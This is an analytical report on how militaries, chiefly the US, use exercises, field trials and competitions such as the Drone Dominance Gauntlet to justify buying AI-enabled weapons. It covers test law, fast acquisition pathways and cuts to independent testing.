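# Using exercise and field-trial results to buy military AI systems

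## Tests, exercises and purchases: the basic ideas

In May 1981 the US Army awarded Ford Aerospace a contract to finish developing the Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The contract included fixed-price options on the first 276 guns. Ford Aerospace had beaten General Dynamics in a "shootoff" between June and November 1980, according to *Sergeant York* (1986), a General Accounting Office audit written for the Senate.

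Armed forces now buy a good deal of artificial intelligence (AI), including drones and command software, after watching it perform in exercises, competitions and field trials. Some place orders soon afterwards. A trial takes days or weeks, while a full test programme can take years, and a successful demonstration in front of soldiers persuades people whom a specification would not. How much the results justify depends on who ran the event, what they recorded, and what the buyer wants to use them to decide.

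### What a buyer has to decide

To choose between suppliers, a buyer needs evidence that compares their systems. If two drones attempt the same task on the same day under the same rules, the buyer learns which did better, even if the task was easier than it would be in combat.

To decide how many units to order, a buyer needs absolute performance figures, because a ranking shows only which products did better. If a drone hits on half its sorties, a brigade that expects to strike 100 targets needs about 200 drones, but if it hits on only a quarter, the brigade needs about 400. The buyer also needs to know how often the product breaks down and how long repairs take.

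The decision to field the product is the hardest of these to support with evidence. The buyer needs evidence that ordinary troops, facing an opponent who is trying to stop them, can do their mission better with the product than with what they already have. The best product in a competition may still not meet that standard.

The 1980 shootoff led the Army to prefer one of two guns, but it also showed that both prototypes had numerous shortcomings. GAO thought it might have been prudent to develop both further before choosing. The Army instead tied its production options to calendar dates and did not require the gun to meet any performance standard first. After a shorter "check test" that left some known faults unresolved, it ordered 146 guns in fiscal years 1982 and 1983, before anyone had tried the weapon in a realistic battlefield setting.

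### Tests, trials and exercises

In developmental testing, developers and programme staff look for faults and check that a system meets its specification. Operational testing assesses whether the system can do its mission when typical military users operate it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, while one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage.

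An exercise is a training or experimentation event in which units rehearse operations. It may include new systems, but testing them is often not its main purpose. A field trial is any event held outdoors, on a range or with a unit, to observe how a system performs. In a competitive trial, the organisers score and rank several suppliers on the same tasks.

The usual arrangements differ as follows, though practice varies a good deal within each row.

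| Event | Who controls the conditions | Who records the data | Repetition of runs | What failure means for the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Developer and programme staff | Engineers, with instruments | Common, under set conditions | Engineers fix the fault and test again |
| Operational testing | A military test agency, under a written plan | The test agency | Planned, within the limits of money and range time | It can delay or end production |
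| Exercise | Exercise staff, with some freedom for the opposing side | Observers, unit staff, sometimes the supplier | Rare | Often nothing that anyone fixed beforehand |
| Field trial | Whoever organises it | The organiser or the supplier | Varies | Depends on what the buyer announced |
| Competitive trial | The organiser, with the same tasks for all | The organiser's scorers | The same tasks for each supplier, often only a few times | A low rank can cost the supplier the order |

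The categories overlap. A competitive trial is a field trial in which competitors are scored, and a supplier may run a field trial as part of another organisation's exercise. A buyer can therefore learn little from an event's label and has to ask about each column of the table separately.

Buyers are drawn to exercises because they are realistic in ways that test ranges are not. Tired soldiers operate the equipment alongside many other duties, radios interfere with one another, and the opposing side does things the engineers did not plan for. These features also make conditions harder to control. The exercise staff have a training timetable to keep and will not repeat a river crossing so that a second supplier can attempt it. If a headquarters with new software plans faster than its neighbour, the software may be the reason, or the headquarters may have had a better chief of staff, an easier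 sector or a quieter night. Separating these explanations takes repeated runs in which one thing changes at a time, which exercises seldom allow. Exercises are also not fully realistic, because safety rules restrict live fire and jamming.

In the summer of 1984, on the Secretary of Defense's orders, the Army held a "limited test" of three production Sergeant York guns at Fort Bliss, Texas. The event fell between categories. *Statement of Henry W. Connor* (Connor 1984), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, describes five days of testing meant to come as close as possible to an operational test. Some in the Army hesitated to call it one because it lacked trained troops, settled doctrine and tactics, and support equipment and spares. The contractor did the maintenance, repairs and data reduction (turning raw recordings into results). Observers still learned that the crews coped well for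 people with little training, and that the gun hit moving targets but had trouble keeping up with the tanks it was supposed to protect. But GAO judged the results inconclusive as a basis for buying more guns, because the conditions were not realistic enough and the runs were too few.

### The law of 1983 and the Sergeant York

The United States had tried to separate testing from buying before. In 1971 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to send it operational test results, and the department told the services to assign such tests to commands independent of the developers, as the National Academies recount. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* described two remaining problems in June 1983. Officials who decided on production gave test results too little weight compared with a programme's priority, the threat, long lead times and the influence of interest groups. The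 data sheets sent to Congress also left out results and known weaknesses.

Connor later gave an example of the second problem. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds from the Sergeant York and drive it 4,000 miles to measure its durability. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove the gun less than 300 miles because it broke down so often. Congress learned from the data sheet only that the number of events was lower than planned.

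In September 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational testing from outside the services. The law came too late to govern the Army's decision to produce the Sergeant York gun, but the gun became an early and very public case for the office.

Two sets of tests in 1985 settled the matter. In the first, a developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 contract specifications (87 per cent), but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 shortfalls particularly significant. For example, the power system ran for 36 hours between failures, while the contract required 260. The contractor's warranty covered specifications of this kind, but not whether the gun would protect anybody in battle.

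The operational test ran from April to June and addressed that other question. The Army ran 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, in which either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun defended a ground force against aircraft. The planners had decided in advance that the Sergeant York would count as effective if friendly losses were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the Vulcan. Four groups of evaluators then drew conclusions from the trials.

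- The Army centre that made the first evaluation doubted that 51 trials were enough, given how many conditions varied within and between them. It gave more weight to over 1,200 separate opportunities to engage aircraft, and found the gun ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency dropped trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. On the smaller set that remained, it found that the gun met the standard.
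- The Army secretary's office, which gave the official Army view, found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct.
- DOT&E found some improvement over the Vulcan but inadequate protection for the force. It also found the gun unsuitable because it was so often under repair.

By the Army's own figures, the gun was available 64 per cent of the time at best, when it was supposed to be available 90 per cent of the time. The figure fell to about 33 per cent once the test agency allowed for waiting time and administration. Helicopters could also stay beyond the gun's range and fire on the troops it was guarding.

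The Department of Defense disputed the suggestion that the Army's view had become more favorable as it moved up the hierarchy. It told GAO that the first evaluation was never meant to be final and that the later ones used fuller results. That may be true, but the interpretations still differed mainly over which trials to count and what to count within them, and a buyer that wants to protect a production line has an obvious interest in both choices. DOT&E's evidence was also limited. Its director, John Krings, conceded in a letter to a congressman that the live-fire part of the tests, against unmanned target aircraft, had significant limitations (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

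Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 of a planned 614 guns had been delivered. By then the department had paid $1.8 billion, according to Time.

The programme's speed alone does not explain the Sergeant York's problems. GAO could not separate the harm done by the buying strategy from the harm done by the gun's technical difficulties, and it credited the fixed-price contract with holding down costs. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar strategy and fielded it in about six years. That weapon was simpler because it did not have to find and track moving targets. Unlike the Sergeant York's original schedule, its schedule also left time for an operational test of production models before the decision on full-scale production.

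Title 10 of the U.S. Code now requires such a test for major weapon programmes. A programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that supply test articles and start up the factory, until initial operational testing is complete. DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Contractor employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs that contractor staff would also do in combat, and computer modelling alone does not count. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense and Congress's defence committees must receive that report before the department decides on full-rate production.

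The rule has gaps that matter for AI. It requires a report, but nothing in the section forbids production after an unfavourable one. It allows low-rate production to begin first, which is the stage at which the Army bought its 146 guns. Purchases too small to count as major programmes are exempt unless the Director designates them. A further exception has applied since December 2025 and is reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an annotated copy of the statute. New programmes for software and certain related hardware, and any others the Secretary designates, need not hold the initial operational test. The services must instead collect data continuously under a single test strategy. DOT&E may see all the raw data and judge whether they suffice, but may not require a particular test plan or approve one in advance.

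Even formal tests often leave questions open. DOT&E, whose staff the Secretary of Defense cut in 2025, was overseeing 173 systems that September. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Reasons for the shortfalls included differences between the tested systems and those in service, and a lack of operational testing before early fielding. DOT&E could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. These programmes had written plans and independent evaluators, which many exercises lack.

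### The kinds of AI that buyers try out

The AI products that appear in military trials do several different jobs, and success looks different in each.

Target recognition software labels objects in pictures or other sensor data, such as marking a vehicle in a drone's video as a tank. Evaluators can count the targets it found, the targets it missed and its false alarms. Terminal guidance tracks a chosen target and steers the weapon towards it during the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the operator's radio link. The natural way to evaluate it is to count hits and misses.

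Swarm control divides work among several drones or vehicles so that one person can direct many. A trial has to test how the group behaves both when everything works and when it loses members or communications. Decision support software gathers reports, builds a picture of the battle and suggests targets or plans to a human staff. Its value lies in the quality and speed of the resulting decisions, which depend heavily on the staff.

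An agentic AI system works toward a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and often keeps a memory between tasks. Two runs from the same starting point can proceed through different steps, and what the system stores during one task may change what it does in a later one.

In most of these events, the score measures the whole product, and the AI is only one part of it. A drone's hit rate also depends on its airframe, battery, radio, camera, fuze and pilot. If the radio link holds on 90 per cent of flights, the software then picks the right target 80 per cent of the time, and the drone strikes that target 90 per cent of the time, the overall hit rate is about 65 per cent. A rival with the same strike rate, a 99 per cent reliable link and 73 per cent correct recognition scores the same. A buyer who sees only the total cannot tell which product has the better AI, or which would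 suffer more from heavier jamming or unfamiliar vehicles. The Sergeant York had the opposite problem, in that its radar and guns were mature designs but engineers had trouble making them work together.

AI also fits awkwardly into the traditional sequence of developmental test, operational test and fielding. Developers keep retraining a model after delivery because it will meet conditions absent from its training data (distribution shift), and earlier tests do not cover the retrained software. Sometimes AI is added to a system only after fielding. The National Academies cite Project Maven, a US effort to find objects in drone imagery automatically. The Air Force added Maven's software to a fielded intelligence system, outside the usual purchasing process. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test such additions.

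## How competition between states shortens the path to a contract

Most AI products reach troops by more regular routes than Maven's software did, but these can also be much shorter than the sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and full-rate production. Defenders of the short routes usually point to what other states are doing. Even GAO, which often criticises hurried programmes, states in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the ability of the United States to compete with countries such as China and Russia depends increasingly on how quickly it can develop and deploy weapons that rely on software.

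A buyer in a hurry has to choose both a form of contract and an acquisition pathway. The contract form governs how the department picks a supplier and pays for the work, while the pathway sets which documents, reviews and tests the programme needs. A buyer can combine the two freely, for example by using an other transaction agreement for a programme in the middle tier of acquisition.

### From a prototype to a production order

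An other transaction agreement is a contract outside the normal procurement rules, and the Department of Defense uses it mostly for prototypes. Section 4022(f) of Title 10 lets the department follow the prototype with a production order from the same supplier without another competition, which makes the agreement attractive to a buyer who has just watched a good trial. The department's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), a proposed rule, restates the two conditions for placing such an order. The department must have chosen the participants in the prototype project by competitive procedures, and they must have "successfully completed" the project.

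Neither condition mentions an operational test, so a great deal depends on what counts as success. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the department's school for acquisition staff, gives the official definition. The responsible official must state in writing that the project did at least one of the following:

- met its key technical goals
- satisfied success metrics that the parties had written into the agreement
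- produced a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies moving to production.

Success metrics give a buyer the strongest justification, because the parties set them before anyone knows the result. They can still be easy or hard to meet. One agreement might require soldiers to hit moving vehicles under jamming, while another might only require the drone to fly ten kilometres and return. The third option needs no standard set in advance. If a drone missed its range goal but impressed a brigade during an exercise, an official could call that an unexpected favourable result and order production.

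The official can also declare success before the project ends, so that useful parts go into production while work on the rest continues. For an AI product, this could mean ordering the airframe and radio while engineers are still changing the target recognition software, in which case troops would receive a combination that nobody had tested.

The competition for a prototype may be the only one the supplier ever faces, so it matters more than its size suggests. The U.S. Code calls for competitive procedures on prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows some awards without competition, but those awards cannot lead to a non-competitive production order under this clause. Under the proposed rule, suppliers need not be told explicitly in the original request that production may follow, so a company that ignores a small prototype competition may later find that it has missed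 the production market as well.

Under the 2023 edition of the U.S. Code, a follow-on order above $100 million requires a senior official to find in writing that the prototype agreement and the follow-on award meet the legal conditions, and that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must also notify Congress's defence committees. This adds a second signature, but the official can rely on the same test evidence.

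Section 4424 of the U.S. Code provides a related route for weapon components and technology prototypes that comes closer to requiring a trial. Besides competition and successful completion, it requires that the production project meet a high-priority need or reduce a weapon's cost, and that a prototype have been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". This is a modest standard. On the department's nine-level technology readiness scale, such a prototype reaches level 6. GAO generally counts technology as mature only from level 7, which requires an operational environment.

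### Which tests each pathway requires

Under the law described earlier, a major weapon programme cannot enter full-rate production until it completes initial operational testing. The faster pathways avoid that rule in different ways.

The middle tier of acquisition is meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded product within about five years. A rapid prototyping effort should end with a prototype that the service can demonstrate in an operational environment. A rapid fielding effort should start from proven technology and put production quantities into service. Congress excluded both from the legal definition of a major programme, even when they cost as much as one, so the rule on initial operational testing does not automatically apply to them. The department's instruction on testing does cover them, and programmes on every pathway must go through repeated cybersecurity tests. DOT&E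 can also place a middle-tier effort on its oversight list, but is not legally required to. GAO put the planned cost of the 23 most expensive middle-tier programmes at $49 billion or more.

The software acquisition pathway replaces one large test with many small ones. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made it the preferred pathway for all software development in weapon programmes. In the planning phase, the programme office writes a Test Strategy setting out how it will test each capability and feature. In the execution phase, developers release the software in short cycles, collect data automatically and reuse test scripts between releases. The December 2025 exemption from the initial operational test also covers new software programmes.

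The urgent capability pathway serves troops who need something for a current or imminent operation, normally within two years. These purchases are usually too small to count as major programmes. The buyer may accept known weaknesses because the troops would otherwise have nothing. That is reasonable for a few dozen drones but would be a poor way to equip a whole army.

| Route | What the buyer must have | What the buyer can skip |
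|---|---|---|
| Major programme, under the standard rule | Initial operational testing and a DOT&E report before full-rate production | Operational testing before low-rate production |
| Follow-on to an other transaction agreement | Competitive selection and a written finding that the prototype project succeeded | A second competition, and any operational test that the pathway does not require |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Cybersecurity tests and other testing under the department's instructions | The initial operational test required by law, unless DOT&E steps in |
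| Software acquisition pathway | A Test Strategy, continuous data collection and cybersecurity tests | The initial operational test, for new programmes since December 2025 |
| Urgent capability pathway | Cybersecurity tests and other testing scaled to the need | Usually the initial operational test |

A fast pathway can have a stronger test policy than a slower one. In December 2025 GAO compared the department's policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early and test repeatedly. It found elements of that practice mainly in the policies for software and urgent purchases, while the policies for major programmes and the middle tier largely lacked them.

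### How the software pathway handles AI

Written policy helps a buyer only if it tells the programme office what to do. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase of the software pathway. The first was a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. It had to run on poorly connected computers near the front. The second was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

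For each programme, they asked whether official guidance gave usable direction on five concerns. They rated guidance as explicit if it set a direct duty, role, decision trigger or content requirement, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if it gave no meaningful help. For the targeting system, guidance was explicit on testing but partial on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps arise from features of AI, not just from loose drafting.

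The "explicit" rating for testing depends on supplementary documents. The core instructions describe the Test Strategy and automated testing but contain little guidance on setting a pass mark for a system whose output varies, or on establishing its operational envelope. That guidance comes from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the department's central office for AI. A programme office that overlooks this advice may test the AI like ordinary software, by checking that fixed inputs give fixed outputs.

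A buyer who relies on trial results should worry most about traceability. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record which data, training settings, model weights and system configuration went into each release. Without this record, the buyer cannot show that the delivered product matches the tested version. Investigators of a targeting failure might also be unable to tell an attack on the code from poisoned training data. Guidance on lifecycle management called for monitoring after the contract award but only partly specified what drop in performance should trigger retraining.

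These ratings are one expert's judgement, because the author with experience of defence acquisition did all the coding. The study covers planning documents, so it cannot show how programmes work in practice. Lugo and Davis drew up their list of documents in November 2025, the month before Congress exempted new software programmes from the initial operational test. The Test Strategy matters more now than when they rated it, because those programmes no longer need that test.

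### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for faster buying in a speech at the National War College in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers something that falls short, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. On this view, a programme office that spends years removing acquisition risk increases operational risk, because troops fight with older equipment while they wait.

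GAO's auditors agree with much of this. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that major programmes are expected to take more than 12 years to deliver even a first capability, and that every month of delay leaves troops with ageing equipment. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. Commercial AI models change in months, so any AI product that follows that timetable will be out of date when it is delivered.

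The reform kept testing but gave programmes more freedom in how they do it. Under the Acquisition Transformation Strategy that the department issued in November 2025, as summarised by GAO, programmes should fit test plans to their size and type and experiment with systems as close as possible to the real product. The department also wants to explore a pathway that would build, test and deliver a "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, within 24 months of a request from commanders.

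Hegseth followed with an AI strategy memo in January 2026, issued by the Department of War (2026), a second name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. He described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future and told officials to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

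In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was accepting that the department will sometimes field models that do not fully behave as intended. But he may have meant imperfect agreement between offices, since the paragraph is about the speed of learning and deployment and does not discuss how models behave, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for agreement with a policy. On either reading, he ranks delay as the greater danger, and he gives no evidence in the memo on the size of either risk.

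The memo treats testing as a possible obstacle. Hegseth listed test and evaluation and certification under the heading of a "wartime approach to blockers", alongside data sharing, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The board cannot cancel an operational test that Congress has required, but many of the tests on the faster pathways are required only by the department's own instructions, which the board could waive.

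Two other orders affect the value of trial results. Hegseth told CDAO to make the latest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. If a unit tries a command tool in a spring exercise, the model inside may have changed before the contract is signed, and again before the unit deploys. He also told CDAO to make sure existing AI policy guidance agrees with the memo. CDAO's supplementary advice earned the software pathway its good rating for testing.

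The strategy nevertheless makes field evidence central. Hegseth wrote that the department would measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with operators giving feedback within days and suppliers sending updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, and officials will review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Drone Dominance, a US competition that awards drone orders based on scores, and the Army's trials of command software during exercises fit the same preference for quick evidence from troops.

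Much depends on whether usage or mission impact carries more weight. Usage is easy to count, but staff officers may open a planning tool every day and still produce worse plans with it. Mission impact is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but it is harder to establish because it requires comparing how the unit did with how it would have done without the tool.

The argument for fielding first and repairing later is strongest for cheap products with obvious faults. If a drone loses its video link, the pilot knows at once and the supplier can start on a fix. Rapid feedback does less to expose faults that are rare or look like success. Targeting software might mislabel vehicles with high confidence for weeks if nobody inspects what the weapons hit. Order size matters too, because a buyer can discard 50 disappointing drones more easily than 50,000.

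### Allied targets and Chinese practice

America's allies have set deadlines of their own. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO governments agreed on a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, in which they aim to adopt new technology within 24 months at most. Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published the same month, set time limits for reaching a contract of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades to them and three months for commercial technology that the forces can use quickly.

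The two sets of targets measure different things, since a British contract may come long before the equipment enters service. A three-month limit allows time for a field trial, but hardly for a trial, a redesign and a second trial. Buyers who want to meet it will depend heavily on evidence that already exists when they start.

Less is publicly known about Chinese practice. The People's Liberation Army advertises some of its purchases, and state media show its drones and robotic vehicles in exercises, but the army publishes nothing comparable to DOT&E's reports on which systems failed and why. Outsiders can therefore learn something about what China wants to buy and how it wants to appear, but little about how well the products work or how much testing comes before an order. Intelligence agencies may know more, but in public the claim that rivals are moving faster rests mainly on announcements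 and displays. These are weaker evidence of fielded capability than the test results American buyers would demand from their own suppliers.

### Fewer independent testers

While the department was widening the fast routes, it was shrinking the office that checks operational tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to remove functions that the law does not require and to reduce its civilian staff. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, which is most of the office's annual cost of about $377 million, as reported by CBS News.

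Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, though not all of the 126 were filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the number filled as 106, while Military Times reported at the time of the order that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The cut was therefore 76 per cent of authorised posts, 72 per cent of filled posts using Breaking Defense's figure, or 63 per cent of civilian staff using Military Times's. Some posts later returned, and the unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026.

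The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some programmes were removed for reasons other than the staff cuts. According to Military Times, GAO found that some had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

The middle tier had little coverage to lose. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of it, yet by February 2026 the office had only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its list. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. (Live-fire tests use real munitions to find out how well a weapon destroys its target, or how well a vehicle survives a hit.)

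The action officers also told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, some of them in fields they did not know well. One was electronic warfare, which matters because jamming is among the main threats to drones. They thought that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The officers had reason to stress the damage, since their colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO reported a higher risk without confirming any case of a faulty system reaching troops. Other effects are easier to verify. When the department stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that manages its test data, DOT&E's access to those data was disrupted for about two months.

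Congress has pushed back, so far with limited results. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the department had not delivered it by May 2026. In August, members of both armed services committees complained in a letter that they had still seen no analysis to justify the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

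That letter also protested a newer restriction. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off the public website. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Only people with a military access card can now read the reports, and the department said that defence partners would keep their access.

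The stated danger is plausible, because AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for a pattern. But the older reports had been public for years, and any state that wanted them has probably kept copies, so the restriction will do more to protect future reports. Critics also think the restriction is unlawful. The letter cites a provision of Title 10 that requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version without dissemination controls, and a campaigner at the Project on Government Oversight pointed to a 2011 law on posting such reports online. For now, journalists and outside researchers can no longer easily compare a supplier's account of a successful trial with what independent testers found later.

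### Does testing cause the delays?

GAO's evidence suggests that weapons arrive late mostly for reasons other than testing, so cutting tests might not save the department much time. In its June 2026 report on waste, GAO blamed programmes that start before anyone has matched the technology, design knowledge, money and time to the need. Officials have an incentive to award large contracts early, because uncommitted money may go to another programme. They then spend years on problems that were present at the start.

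Some major programmes told GAO that they were late because of immature technology, faulty software or poor test results. A poor result can stop a programme for months, but the test has usually only revealed an existing fault. Without the test, troops would get the product sooner, but with the fault still in it. Delays in development can also make testing late. Eight programmes postponed steps such as the start or end of initial operational testing, or the decision on full production.

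Hegseth's complaint does have some support. A programme that saves its testing for one large event near the end will find faults when the design is expensive to change. GAO criticised the department's test policies for their lack of early, repeated testing. Better timing could shorten programmes without reducing the evidence, whereas dropping a test saves time only if the product would have passed it.

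Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO reviewed entered the middle tier, a lighter acquisition process, with immature technology. Some had technology only at readiness level 3 or 4, where engineers are still proving concepts and parts in a laboratory. Eleven programmes began without identifying their critical technologies, so nothing prompted them to assess those technologies. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies in its XM30 infantry vehicle, and then found several of them immature.

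The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, is a costly example. It has gone through both middle-tier routes, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. GAO reported that after three acquisition efforts since 2018 and an estimated $1.8 billion, the system has yet to deliver an operational capability. The Army received nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. It will store them and may use some for testing.

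By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered rapid fielding with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. It is a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades, so other mature products may not do as well. Still, the comparison suggests that readiness at the start affects speed more than the number of tests.

In July 2026 GAO recommended that programmes meant for rapid delivery begin only with mature technology, or develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed. A trial in realistic conditions can help show that a technology has reached level 7. If the department adopts the rule, a buyer could demand that evidence before starting a programme, instead of using the same trial to justify its first large order.

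## How a drone competition turns scores into orders

In the Drone Dominance Program, a trial justifies the first large order. Companies bring small attack drones to an Army base, troops fly them against mock targets, and officials rank the results. The top companies then receive orders for thousands of drones, with larger orders going to those ranked higher.

The programme has $1.1 billion and aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Department of Defense, runs it with the Test Resource Management Center, the office responsible for the department's test ranges. Each of the four phases begins with a competition called a Gauntlet. Officials announce prices and quantities beforehand so companies can raise money and prepare their factories before they win any orders.

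The first two rounds covered one-way attack drones, which carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. Many are first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. According to S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued to invite companies to the second phase, these orders are legally prototype awards under an other transaction agreement, even when one covers 8,000 drones, and a successful delivery can lead to a follow-on production order.

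### Two hours' training and ten kilometres

The department published its first request on 17 December 2025 and stopped taking applications on 13 January. Hundreds of companies applied, and officials chose 25 based on their written applications. The final results list 26 companies, the additional one being Skycutter, the London company that won. DroneXL (2026) reported that Skycutter was missing from the list published on 3 February, and got no immediate explanation from the department.

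Gauntlet I ran from mid-February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Each company had two hours to teach military operators to fly its drone. According to the programme's head, Travis Metz, cited in Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, about 60 operators from the Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces took part. They flew roughly 800 sorties over two weeks, or about 31 per company.

- In open country, operators had to find and strike stationary targets at up to 10 kilometres, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once.
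- In a mock town, they searched for targets at shorter range, and in some runs had to fly one room deep into a building.
- Companies could also choose to fly a live warhead at a target, with their own pilots at the controls.

Officials did not jam the drones. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* says the long-range task took place "in a non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* says the first phase explicitly excluded resistance to counter-drone measures. Pilots still had trouble with radio links because the Georgia pines weakened the signal. Metz called this unintended but valuable.

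Accounts disagree about night flying in the first round. Metz describes urban flights by day and night, Inside Unmanned Systems lists night operations as untested, and Defense Daily mentions only an unranked night strike. The department later presented night operations as an expansion for the second round. The most likely explanation is that some drones flew at night in the first round but those flights counted little or not at all toward the ranking.

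### How the points add up

DroneXL reported that the programme posted its scoring method beside the leaderboard. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, each drone received a score from 0 to 100 that combined its long-range mission results, its urban mission results, the operators' evaluation and an estimate of the company's production capacity. Neither outlet gives the weights of these four components.

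Evaluators watching the missions recorded strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. The operators answered questions about usability, awareness of their surroundings and how practical the drone would be in the field. Metz reports that answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. The question is therefore a useful summary but not independent evidence, since an operator who has just watched a drone hit its target will naturally want to take it to battle.

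A combined score can hide the result a commander cares about most. If the four components counted equally, a drone with 80 points in both missions but 60 from the operators and 60 for production would score 70 overall. So would a drone with 60 in both missions and 80 for the other two components, even though it was worse at hitting targets. The actual results include milder cases. General Cherry, a Ukrainian company, ranked seventh in long-distance strike but won no order, and several companies ranked in urban strike also missed the main leaderboard.

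Skycutter won with 99.3 points, ahead of Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3. It came first in long-distance strike, second in urban strike and third in the operators' evaluation, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. A near-perfect total is odd given those lower placings. Skycutter may have trailed the leaders only slightly in the categories it didn't win, or bonus points for the live-warhead task may have made up the difference. (Inside Unmanned Systems reported such points, while Defense Daily called that task unranked.) An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how the scores were weighted.

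Lower down, the scores were closer together. The companies in sixth to eleventh place scored between 72.9 and 70.0, and the last four were 0.1 points apart. Metz acknowledged that weather, differences between operators and the complexity of an outdoor range had added noise to the data. Differences of 0.1 points could easily come from any of these, but they still decided who got the larger order.

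### Rank and delivery

The programme had planned for 12 winners but chose 11. Order sizes fell with rank, from up to 2,500 drones for first place to 1,500 for eleventh, at no more than $5,000 each. Metz told senators that the companies would have five months to deliver. Half the drones were due within two and a half months, and late deliveries could lead to a lower price or a cancelled order.

Official figures for the total number of drones ordered differ. In June the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* quoted Metz as saying that the department had ordered 30,000 drones, and the Drone Dominance Program's website gave the same number. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reported that the programme's order tracker showed only 22,320 on 25 August.

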